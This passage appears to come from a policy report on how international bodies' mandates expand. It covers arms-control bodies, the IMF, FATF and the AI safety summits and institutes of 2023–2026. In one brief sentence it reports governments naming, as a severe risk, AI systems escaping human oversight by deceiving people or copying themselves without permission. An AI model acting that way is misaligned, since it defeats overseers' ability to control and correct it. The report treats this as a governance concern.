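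In November 2002 the Council gave UNMOVIC much stronger rights of access but did not change its purpose or extend its work beyond Iraq. The inspectors worked there for less than four months and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, without finding stockpiles of banned weapons. American teams then took over the search. UNMOVIC's remaining staff in New York, funded from Iraq's oil revenue, studied satellite images and wrote quarterly reports for four more years.

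Some arms control experts wanted to keep this expertise in a permanent UN unit that could inspect other countries for biological weapons or missiles, something no treaty body did. The Council did not take this up, but it was also slow to close UNMOVIC. Ending the mandate took a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and Russia wanted the inspectors to certify first that Iraq had been disarmed. Iraq's new government asked the Council to end the mandate, and in June 2007 the Council did so by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining.

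### The test-ban commission

The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty has neither closed nor taken on a second mandate. Governments signed the treaty in 1996 and set up the commission in Vienna that November to build the treaty's monitoring network and prepare for its entry into force. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, eight have not done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The commission was supposed to hand over to a permanent organization once the treaty took effect, but because it has not, the commission is still doing preparatory work almost thirty years later.

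The network is designed to have 321 stations, which detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, including those from earthquakes, and sample the air for radioactive particles. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed about 230,000 people, warning centers asked for the data, and the commission's members agreed to provide them, first as a trial and from 2006 as a regular service. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the stations tracked radioactive material around the world.

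The treaty says that countries should benefit from the monitoring technology for peaceful purposes, so the commission could share its data without reinterpreting the text. Sharing the data required no new stations and gave the commission no new power over any government. It also gave governments that cared little about nuclear tests a reason to keep paying for the network. The treaty still leaves it to member states, not the commission's staff, to judge whether a suspicious signal was a nuclear explosion.

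### Comparing them with the bodies that widened

| Body | Could the task end? | Fixed target | Open-ended phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship Council | Yes, with the last territory's independence | Eleven territories | Broad aims, but only in those territories |
| COCOM | Only if the rivalry with the Soviet bloc ended | Communist states | "Strategic" goods |
| UNMOVIC | Yes, once Iraq had disarmed | Iraq | Very little |
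| Test-ban commission | Yes, once the treaty is in force | None, but a single kind of event | None |

A fixed target seems to limit a body's mandate more than precise wording does. The three bodies that stopped work were each tied to particular places or governments, and stopped once those no longer needed supervising or restraining. Two of them had vague terms in their mandates, but this did little harm while the target stayed the same. The Security Council, the IMF and the Financial Action Task Force have no fixed target, so they can always take on another country.

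The end of the Soviet threat doesn't fully explain why COCOM closed, because NATO was also created in response to that threat and went on to find new work. The two had nearly the same members, since by 1990 COCOM included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. But NATO had a treaty, a large staff and a military command that could run operations in Bosnia, while COCOM had a small office and a set of lists. This fits both Wallander's argument about reusable assets and Debre and Dijkstra's finding on staff size. One comparison isn't enough to tell which difference was decisive, and governments also had a commercial reason to drop the export controls.

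The OPCW is the natural comparison for the test-ban commission because both serve a ban on one class of weapon and rely on technical staff. The OPCW's members widened its work after a government that had joined the convention used chemical weapons against its own people. The test-ban commission has not faced a similar case. North Korea, which never signed the treaty, carried out all six confirmed nuclear tests between 1999 and 2025 and announced them. Nobody knows whether the commission's members would keep its staff out of the dispute if a signatory tested in secret and denied it. The commission may have stayed narrow because of its treaty, or because nobody has yet had a strong reason to widen its work.

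These four cases have the same selection problem as the famous ones, since they attract attention because they did not widen. The statistics avoid that problem but are cruder. Hooghe and colleagues' averages do not separate subjects that governments added by treaty from those that crept in without one. Debre and Dijkstra's models explain survival, and a body can survive for a century without its mandate changing. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that every international body expands, and the average for task-specific bodies suggests that adding subjects is fairly unusual. It does not show how much of the difference between bodies comes from the treaty's wording and how much from whether a crisis ever tested that wording.

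## AI safety summits, institutes and scientific panels since 2023

Governments began building international arrangements for advanced AI only in 2023, with an initial focus close to a catastrophe-only mandate. None of the resulting bodies is based on a treaty, and heads of government, ministers and scientists have rewritten the bodies' remits several times in three years. The bodies therefore offer the most direct evidence so far on whether governments keep attending to severe risk when nothing obliges them to.

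### Four declarations

Britain convened the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its agenda for frontier AI is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to deal with them.

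The Bletchley Declaration also covered issues other than catastrophic risk. Before turning to frontier AI, the signatories discussed housing, schools, bias, privacy and the UN's development goals, and they called the risks of everyday AI uses "critically important". They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. These passages probably made it easier for countries with few or no frontier developers, such as Kenya and Nigeria, to sign. They also allowed a later host to cite Bletchley in support of almost any agenda.

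South Korea and Britain ran the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol called for an AI ecosystem that was safe, innovative and inclusive, as The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted all three as "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers signed a longer statement that added copyright, worker retraining and the energy use of data centers to the agenda. Both texts appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

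They also became more exact about severe risk, describing two dangerous abilities: helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies signed separate safety commitments. The first widening of the summits' scope therefore did not weaken the written treatment of severe risk, although China did not sign the ministers' statement.

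Safety, the original subject of the summits, received little attention at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris in February 2025. In the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025), Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, wrote that the summit would focus on "the future of our societies". The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities, including digital divides, jobs and the environment, and covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and the risks to "information integrity". They did not mention frontier AI or the thresholds their ministers had planned in Seoul.

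The organizers had settled on the thin treatment of safety before the American vice president, JD Vance, spoke on the summit's last day. The Council of the EU (2025) had circulated a draft on 7 February that already contained the safety paragraph word for word. Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, but his speech came too late to explain the paragraph.

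According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the summit statement, though the French list reaches that number by counting Estonia twice. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026) has seven pillars and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks, whereas in New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also backed voluntary measures led by industry.

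The host again chose the emphasis. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, told reporters that everyone had accepted the aim of bringing AI services to all of society (The Week, 2026). Many participants also hoped that middle powers could keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026). The companies' promises changed in the same way, from the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" made in Seoul to the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" made in New Delhi. The first of the New Delhi commitments was to share evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

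| Summit | Declared aim | Severe risk | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safe development of frontier AI | Catastrophic harm named, with an agenda for research and national policy | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Two dangerous abilities described, thresholds planned | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) |
| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | One paragraph, mostly about the earlier summits | 58 countries by the official count, without the US and UK |
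| New Delhi, 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

The number of endorsements rose as attention to severe risk fell, which seems to count against Bayer's expectation that a narrow aim would attract very different governments. But both the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which concentrated most on severe risk. Endorsing a declaration is also easy when it requires nothing. Britain turned down the Paris statement partly because it neglected national security, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less about severe harm. The lists of signatories are therefore weak evidence of what governments care about. The agendas are better evidence, though mainly of what the host cares about.

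### Geneva and Bridgetown

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, alongside a UN agency's annual fair for useful applications of AI. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists its two priorities as AI for prosperity and progress, and "the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The declared aims therefore include safety again, but they concern the safe use of AI, whereas Bletchley was about safe development. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate, and has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

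In 2026, severe risk returned to international diplomacy, mostly outside this series. In September, Norway and Finland launched a call for the control of frontier AI models. In November, Macron, whose own summit had left the subject out, issued a "Paris Call" on AI safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, but that CeSIA, a French safety group, criticized it for lacking effective means of enforcement.

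On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit in Bridgetown with "AI safety" in its title. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the plan was neither a treaty nor regulation, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports.

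The event's agenda was already broader than its title. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The closing Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres also wants a capacity-building fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the declaration names no donors and that there was no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

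Some of this is ordinary bargaining by poorer countries, which want something in return for their support, but part of it concerns safety on any reasonable reading. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government that can't test an imported model or respond to an attack faces the same dangers as the country that built it, with less protection. The UN's scientific panel had reported the day before that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. "Safety" is thus an open-ended criterion, much like the IMF's "macrocritical", and a body with that word in its charter could reasonably read it to cover work on translation and computer chips.

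### The national institutes

The national institutes that test advanced models narrowed their mandates in 2025. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its first plans covered dangerous capabilities, loss of control and AI's effects on society. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

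Kyle's announcement removed two politically awkward subjects, but the institute's work still extended beyond catastrophic risks. It gained a new team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are serious crimes that police forces already handle. The term "security" also proved easy to stretch. The change was smaller than it looked, since the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had concentrated on security from the start. It went on to fund research on keeping advanced systems under human control, and its scientists continued to study how well chatbots can change people's political opinions.

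The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department had created the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order by President Joe Biden that Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

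Lutnick also made the center the industry's main point of contact in the government, told it to assess foreign AI systems, and asked it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which measured among other things how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The center therefore had fewer harms to study than the old institute but more purposes, and one of them, helping American companies, could conflict with strict testing. The IAEA has had a similar tension between its purposes since 1956, but its founders wrote both into a statute that governments ratified, whereas in Britain and the United States a single minister could change the institute's remit with an announcement.

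The institutes also cooperate through an international network. The leaders wrote in Seoul that they wanted it "to accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. The members began with AI-generated content, joint testing of models and methods of risk assessment. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

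Under the new name, members can work on how to test a model without agreeing on which harms matter most. This is useful because Britain and the United States have just dropped the word "safety" from their own institutes' names, while other members have kept it. But agreeing to work on measurement doesn't limit which subjects the members take up. The same methods can be used to test whether a model helps someone grow a virus or whether it gives good medical advice in Swahili, so members will have to decide repeatedly what is worth measuring. Still, the institutes kept their focus on severe risks better than the declarations did. Even after dropping "safety" from its name, the American center kept testing models for weapons and cyberattack risks, probably because national security officials wanted the results.

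### Two scientific assessments

The governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the evidence, and Britain commissioned one, the International AI Safety Report, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covers only general-purpose AI, the kind that can perform many different tasks, and does not recommend policies. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to continue with "future evidence-based reports on AI risk". The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

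That first edition was broader than its origins suggested. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration, and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. For the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped all six of those sections. They kept the effects on jobs and added a section on human autonomy, so the report still covers more than catastrophic risks.

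This is the best example in AI governance of a project choosing to narrow its remit, and it happened in the same month that governments in New Delhi adopted a declaration without the word "risk". The project had a permanent subject, the same chair for both editions and a small secretariat inside the British institute, while the summit had a new host each time. The project also had a reason to specialize, because the UN was setting up a broader panel.

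The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their job is to assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI outside the military field, and to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Assembly also created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss the findings. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

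| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | British commission after Bletchley | General Assembly resolution |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Change of scope | Narrower in its second edition | None so far |

When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's competence. The objection is legally weak, since the Assembly may commission studies on nearly any subject and the panel can't bind anyone. But the panel's terms are about as open-ended as a scientific body's can be, so it could expand its work considerably without exceeding them.

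The panel has addressed severe risk despite its broad remit. In September 2026 it published a report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and on the loss of human control over them. Two months later it published a brief on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Its terms allow members to cover both subjects but do not require them to cover either, so a future group of forty could write about farming and schools instead and still be within its mandate. One year of work is too little to tell which subjects the panel will favor.

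### How far the summits resemble a chartered body

A chartered organization would probably drift more slowly than the summits did. Each summit host wrote a new agenda, with no founding text to amend and no staff assigned to continue earlier work, so abandoning the thresholds in Paris required no vote. A government that wanted a treaty organization to drop its central task would need an amendment or at least a decision by the members, and inspections would continue in the meantime. The OPCW kept verifying the destruction of chemical weapons even when its members agreed on little else.

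The summits also failed in a different way from the IMF and the Financial Action Task Force, which added subjects but kept their original ones. At the summits, new subjects displaced the original one in little more than two years. A charter protects better against displacement than against addition, because it can impose a duty to monitor severe risks that continues even when members' interests change. This protection is incomplete, since the IMF's experience with a flat budget suggests that adding subjects can leave less time for each.

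Many of the governments that wanted access, jobs and languages on the agenda in Paris and New Delhi would also be members of a new AI organization. Those that build no frontier models would have less reason to pay for a body that only restrains other countries' companies. The IAEA's founders faced the same difficulty in 1956 and responded by promising technical help in the Statute. No government has yet had to choose between ratifying an AI treaty limited to catastrophic risks and ratifying a broader one, so the summits don't show how many would keep to a narrow mandate once they had accepted it in law.

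## What drove the widening and what restrained it

The table answers the five questions for the six main cases.

| Body | Founding purpose | Phrase stretched | Who pushed | Main check | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Keep international peace and security | "Threat to the peace" | Permanent members, usually with wide support | Veto; a European court on sanctions against individuals | Ended many measures but disowned no reading |
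| NATO | Defend members' territory | "Preservation of peace and security" | Member governments | Each government's choice whether to send troops | Large missions are over, wider tasks remain |
| IMF | Monetary cooperation and short-term loans | "High employment and real income", later "macrocritical" | Staff, managing directors, the US Treasury | US pressure; the 85 percent rule for amendments | Partly, around 2000 and in 2025 |
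| IAEA | Promote civil nuclear energy and keep its help out of weapons | "All" nuclear material | Secretariat and Board, after Iraq | Each state's consent | Only in single countries, such as Iran |
| OPCW | Abolish chemical weapons | The "origin" of weapons used | Britain and a two-thirds majority | Budget votes, which the opponents lost | No |
| Financial Action Task Force | Counter the laundering of drug money | "Other threats to the integrity of the financial system" | Member governments | IMF and World Bank objections to its first list | Dropped no subject, softened its rule on charities |

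The cases differ most in who pushed for a wider mandate. Political scientists have attributed this kind of widening to staff, powerful members, emergencies and the work itself. Each explanation fits some of these cases much better than others.

### Staff interests and staff culture

Delegation theory borrows its terms from economics. The member states are the "principal" and the international body is their "agent", which may have aims of its own. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), found that states delegate to international bodies for much the same reasons as politicians delegate to domestic agencies, and use similar means to control them. They call it agency slack when the agent acts independently in a way the principal does not want.

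Staff have slack because no treaty covers every situation and they know more about their work than governments do. When a result displeases a government, its diplomats often can't tell whether the staff or outside events caused it. If the member governments are also divided, they can't agree on a correction, so staff can widen the mandate a little at a time without provoking one.

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack*, looked for the conditions that produce slack in sixteen UN institutions. They could not observe slack directly, so they recorded whether members reacted by hiring an evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or the staff. Two combinations of conditions went with slack. In one, the staffing rules favored the officials and outside groups had wide access to the institution. In the other, the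 staffing rules favored the officials and the institution had broad delegated powers and a vague mandate, so a vague mandate was not enough by itself.

This measure misses slack that nobody punished, and it can count a quarrel among members as disobedience by staff. One of the paper's examples is UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, which admitted Palestine in 2011. The United States blamed the secretariat, stopped paying its dues and left in 2019. But member governments had voted for the admission, and a decision that most of them wanted is hard to describe as slack.

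The theory best fits the IAEA's state-level concept, because many governments were slow to understand the change and critics needed about two years to get the concept's limits in writing. It does not fit the Financial Action Task Force, which had three full-time staff when it began, or the OPCW, where members voted openly for the new power.

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), objected that delegation theorists have to assume what the staff want. Drawing on the sociology of bureaucracy, they argued that officials have influence because governments accept their rules and expertise as impartial, which lets them define what counts as "development" or who is a "refugee". Attachment to rules can also lead officials to put procedure ahead of the mission, which Barnett and Finnemore call a pathology. In a 2004 book they added that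 officials tend to define problems in ways that call for more work by their own organization, even when nobody is seeking a bigger budget.

The IMF's surveillance best supports this explanation. To the Fund's economists, almost any problem that touches public finances looks like their business. An Australian Treasury paper warned that "virtually every aspect of an economy can be said to be macro-economically relevant". In 2024 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office was still asking what time horizon staff should use when judging whether a subject is macrocritical. The horizon matters because many more subjects affect a country's stability over thirty years than over three.

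Culture changes slowly, however, so it can't explain why the Fund reorganized its climate and gender work within months of Scott Bessent's complaint. It also doesn't easily explain why, after 1991, IAEA officials asked governments for the powers they lacked. Attributing this to an unusually legalistic culture at the Agency doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation that allows for any culture can fit any outcome.

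### Powerful members

Babb and Buira's term "mission push" describes expansion started by a dominant government. In a working paper, *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) tried to separate this from staff-led expansion by measuring what staff are hired to do. Liu collected 630,500 job postings that 234 organizations published between 2007 and 2024, and trained a language model to sort them by subject. Liu then examined how bodies without a climate or AI mandate reacted when those subjects suddenly became prominent, around the 2015 Paris climate talks and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as each body's leading state, and tracked how often that state raised the subject in its speeches to the UN General Assembly.

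Where the leading state had become more interested in climate, climate's share of the work in new postings rose by about 14 percentage points within a year, compared with bodies remote from the subject. Liu found no significant change where the leading state's interest had not grown. After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, climate's share fell by about 26 points at development organizations led by the United States, compared with bodies led by other states.

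Mandates could widen without orders from the leading states. Liu found that across 90 organizations, money earmarked for climate did not predict more climate hiring in the following years, which suggests that officials acted before the money arrived. Interviews with fourteen staff members also suggested this. Two former senior IMF officials said that in quiet years the Fund's leaders "need to look for other things to do". At the Caribbean Development Bank, many members and the staff wanted more work with private companies, but the bank made little progress on this because Canada was not interested. The bank did more on gender, which Canada favored.

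The AI result is weaker. The combined share of AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points where the leading state cared about AI, but AI alone made up well under 1 percent of posting content across all the bodies, so much of the rise was probably ordinary telecommunications work. Liu also classed the United States and China as uninterested in international AI governance, although both had mentioned AI in their speeches.

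These findings seem to contradict Hooghe and colleagues, who found that domination by one member did not reliably predict growth. But they counted the policy areas that members had formally assigned, while Liu counted what new staff would work on. A dominant member may strongly influence how a body uses its existing mandate but have little effect on how many subjects its members add to it.

Pressure from a powerful member best explains the IMF's structural conditions and its retreat in 2025. It also helps explain why staff initiatives go in some directions, though officials often go further than the powerful member wants. In 2023, for example, Jay Shambaugh, a Treasury official in the Biden administration, said that the Fund "should not be experts on climate issues", even though the administration supported international climate action. The explanation fails for the IAEA, because no powerful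 state could make Brazil accept the Additional Protocol. It is also weak for the OPCW, where Britain won by collecting 82 votes.

### Leaps in a crisis

Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that "creep" is the wrong word for some of the largest expansions. In what he calls an authority leap, an international body takes on new powers suddenly and openly, and its leaders justify them as necessary in an emergency. The body takes over functions that belonged to others and overrides rights that states or individuals previously held. Its most powerful members at least tacitly agree, so staff are not escaping their control.

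Resolution 1373, the Security Council's general law on terrorism, is his clearest example. The United States drafted most of the text, and the Council held no public debate. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" a Colombian diplomat on the Council later asked.

The World Health Organization widened its mandate without prompting from any government. Its 1969 rules let it publish information about an outbreak only if the affected state approved. In 2003, as the lung disease SARS spread, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland and her staff warned travelers away from ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, although China objected fiercely. Most governments thought the campaign had worked. In 2005 member governments revised the rules to approve the wider mandate the staff had already used, and gave the Director-General the power to declare an international health emergency.

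Such powers tend to last. Kreuder-Sonnen observes that the states that gain from them are usually the ones best able to block their repeal, and that voting rules requiring unanimity or a large majority make a new power as hard to remove as the old text was to change. Courts hesitate to overrule emergency measures, and in international law a practice that enough states accept can become a precedent. Before Resolution 1540, a sizable group of states, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, argued that the Council should not legislate, but they secured only changes to the wording. In 2014 the Council ordered all states to act against people traveling to fight for the Islamic State group, and hardly any government objected.

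This explanation fits the Security Council and the Financial Action Task Force after September 2001, and the Council's caution over COVID-19, when the United States and China could not agree. It does not fit the IMF's surveillance, which expanded one subject at a time in years without a common emergency, or the slow growth of peacekeeping mandates. Kreuder-Sonnen chose his cases to show that leaps occur, so they don't show how often a crisis produces one. A leap may also depend on earlier creep. By 2001 the Council had spent ten years extending "threat to the peace" to cover problems from refugees to famine, which probably made it easier to accept a finding that terrorism in general was such a threat.

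### When one task requires the next

The American political scientist Ernst Haas developed the idea of spillover in the 1950s from his study of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. A common market in coal has little effect if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so governments that want the market have a reason to cooperate on freight rates too. Officials and interest groups then press for further cooperation. Haas did not think the process was automatic, and in the 1970s, after French resistance had slowed European integration, he described theories of regional integration, including his own, as obsolescent.

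The Financial Action Task Force's early move from drug money to serious crime in general fits Haas's idea closely. Once banks checked their customers, launderers had a reason to turn to casinos and lawyers, so one extension led to the next. The IAEA's search for undeclared sites also fits well, since inspectors who saw only what Iraq declared could not verify its promise.

Spillover does not explain why the Task Force took on terrorist financing, because it could have pursued criminal money for decades without doing so. The explanation is also easy to abuse, since almost any official can claim that the existing task requires the next one. The IMF could have said this about ending Indonesia's clove monopoly. The claim is convincing only if the original task would fail without the addition. Feldstein applied much the same standard to the Fund's conditions when he asked whether a reform was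 necessary to restore a country's access to foreign capital.

### Restraints that stopped or reversed a task

A restraint deserves a high rank if it stopped something that influential members or staff wanted. On that standard, the evidence from these cases supports roughly the following order:

| Restraint, strongest first | Stopped or undid | Did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent by each state | The IAEA's wider access in Brazil and Egypt | The state-level concept |
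| Veto or consensus | The Security Council's climate resolution, 2021 | Attribution at the OPCW, where a majority could decide |
| Pressure or exit by a dominant member | Separate climate and gender units at the IMF | UNESCO's admission of Palestine |
| Courts | The EU's freeze on Kadi's assets | Any new subject |
| Amendment rules | IMF authority over capital controls | Reinterpretation of the existing text |
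| Flat budgets | Depth of the IMF's newer work | The newer subjects themselves |
| Independent evaluation | No subject | Any of the IMF's five strategies |
| Sunset clauses | No subject | Four additions to the Task Force's work |

Fresh consent ranks first among the restraints because a state that does nothing is not bound, whereas under every other arrangement somebody has to act to stop the change. But it leads to uneven coverage, and the states that stay out may be the ones that most need watching. It protects a state only where the body needs something from it, such as entry to a building. The IAEA, for example, changed how it analyzed information without needing any state's signature.

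A veto restrains a mandate only if the member that holds it cares enough to use it. No member of the Financial Action Task Force ever blocked a renewal of its mandate, and China repeatedly abstained in the Security Council, which let broad readings of the Charter pass. Once a body has widened its mandate, the same veto protects the wider mandate, because any permanent member of the Security Council can block the repeal of Resolution 1373.

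Pressure from a dominant member is the only restraint that has clearly pushed a widened mandate back. *Regaining control of errant agents*, which compares the European Commission and the World Health Organization, attributes members' ability to recover control partly to the credibility of their sanctions. Washington's sanctions were credible in April 2025 because President Trump was already withdrawing the United States from several international organizations and some people feared the IMF would be next (Fitzgerald 2025, *Reforms needed at IMF and World Bank, US Treasury Secretary says*).

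This kind of pressure follows the interests of the member applying it. In April 2026 Bessent repeated his demand that the IMF drop its climate policies, but he also called on the World Bank to finance critical minerals (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). That would help the United States depend less on China. Such pressure can also weaken an institution's independence. GZERO Media reports that the IMF dropped the economist Ricardo Reis as a candidate for chief economist after he criticized Trump's tariffs.

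A dominant member can also stop a body's original work along with its overreach. Successive American administrations accused the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, of inventing rules, and blocked the appointment of new judges. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals.

Courts have protected people from particular measures, but none has removed a subject from a body's mandate. They are also cautious in a crisis. In 2012 an Irish member of parliament challenged the eurozone's new rescue fund, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it while the crisis was still going on.

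Amendment rules can stop only changes that require new treaty text. The IMF's 85 percent rule for amendments gave members time to abandon the proposal on capital controls. At the OPCW, the majority avoided the amendment rule by reinterpreting the Chemical Weapons Convention. Strict amendment rules work best alongside some limit on reinterpretation, such as the International Court of Justice's finding that the World Health Organization's mandate did not extend to the legality of nuclear weapons.

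### Restraints that only starved new tasks of money

A tight budget seldom stops a body from taking on a new task, but it does limit how well the body performs it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that staff covered the newer subjects with reallocated money, internal savings and overtime while the Fund's budget stayed flat. When the Executive Board discussed the evaluation, some directors wanted the Fund to set priorities within its budget and a few thought it needed more money, but neither response removes a subject from the Fund's work.

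A punitive budget freeze also failed to restrain the World Health Organization. Members froze its regular budget after UN inspectors reported in 1993 that the organization was failing to improve local health systems. Ten years later, its staff claimed new powers over SARS. Reserving donations for a single purpose restricts staff more than a general freeze does, but Liu's results suggest that they can still find money for new work elsewhere in the budget.

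Independent evaluation depends on other people to act on it. The IMF's evaluators are well protected, with access to almost any internal document and their own budget, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). That budget has been flat in real terms since 2010. Their 2024 study showed how the Fund's mandate had widened in practice, and no outsider could have done this as well. Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director, fully endorsed the recommendations on clearer guidance and better budget data, but gave only qualified support to changing how the Fund takes decisions, according to an IMF statement (2024). Much of the widening had happened in that decision process.

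Sunset clauses rank last because they work only if someone refuses to renew, and the governments that vote on renewal are usually the ones that wanted the work. Germany's yearly votes on military missions have more effect because ministers need the Bundestag's approval. An expiry date may therefore be a stronger restraint if a separate body with its own voters decides on renewal.

### Serving the founding purpose or replacing it

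A wider mandate may help a body do the job it was founded for, or it may take staff and money away from that job. One test, as with spillover, is whether the original task would fail without the new one. The IAEA's Additional Protocol passes easily. The OPCW's power to name attackers passes less clearly, because stockpile destruction could continue without it, although the ban would be weaker if members could break it anonymously.

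A treaty or a list of subjects won't show what happened to an agency's original work. UNESCO's formal responsibility for education has not changed since its founding, but Liu found that education's share of the agency's job postings has fallen. Observers often attribute the decline to the loss of American money. If they are right, a member that cut its funding to punish overreach also weakened the agency's original work.

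Job data can mislead about how far a mandate has changed. Liu classes about 40 percent of the IAEA's staff work as outside its core subject of energy, because it concerns matters such as health and farming. But much of this work serves one of the Agency's two original purposes, promoting civil uses of atomic energy. Liu also finds that the Asian Development Bank, set up to reduce poverty, now puts climate ahead of development. Climate work seems to have replaced development work, though some of it may be development work under a new label. For example, one posting is for an economist to prepare farm loans, which development banks have always made, with climate resilience as an added aim.

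Bessent said in an April 2025 speech that climate, gender and social issues were "crowding out" the IMF's "work on critical macroeconomic issues", as Fitzgerald reported. Liu's figures provide limited support for this claim. Taxation and macroeconomic policy, financial regulation and financial stability were the three largest subjects in the Fund's postings between 2007 and 2024, ahead of development and the environment. But an average over eighteen years could hide a recent decline in the top three, and the Fund could not settle the question itself because it did not record staff time by policy area.

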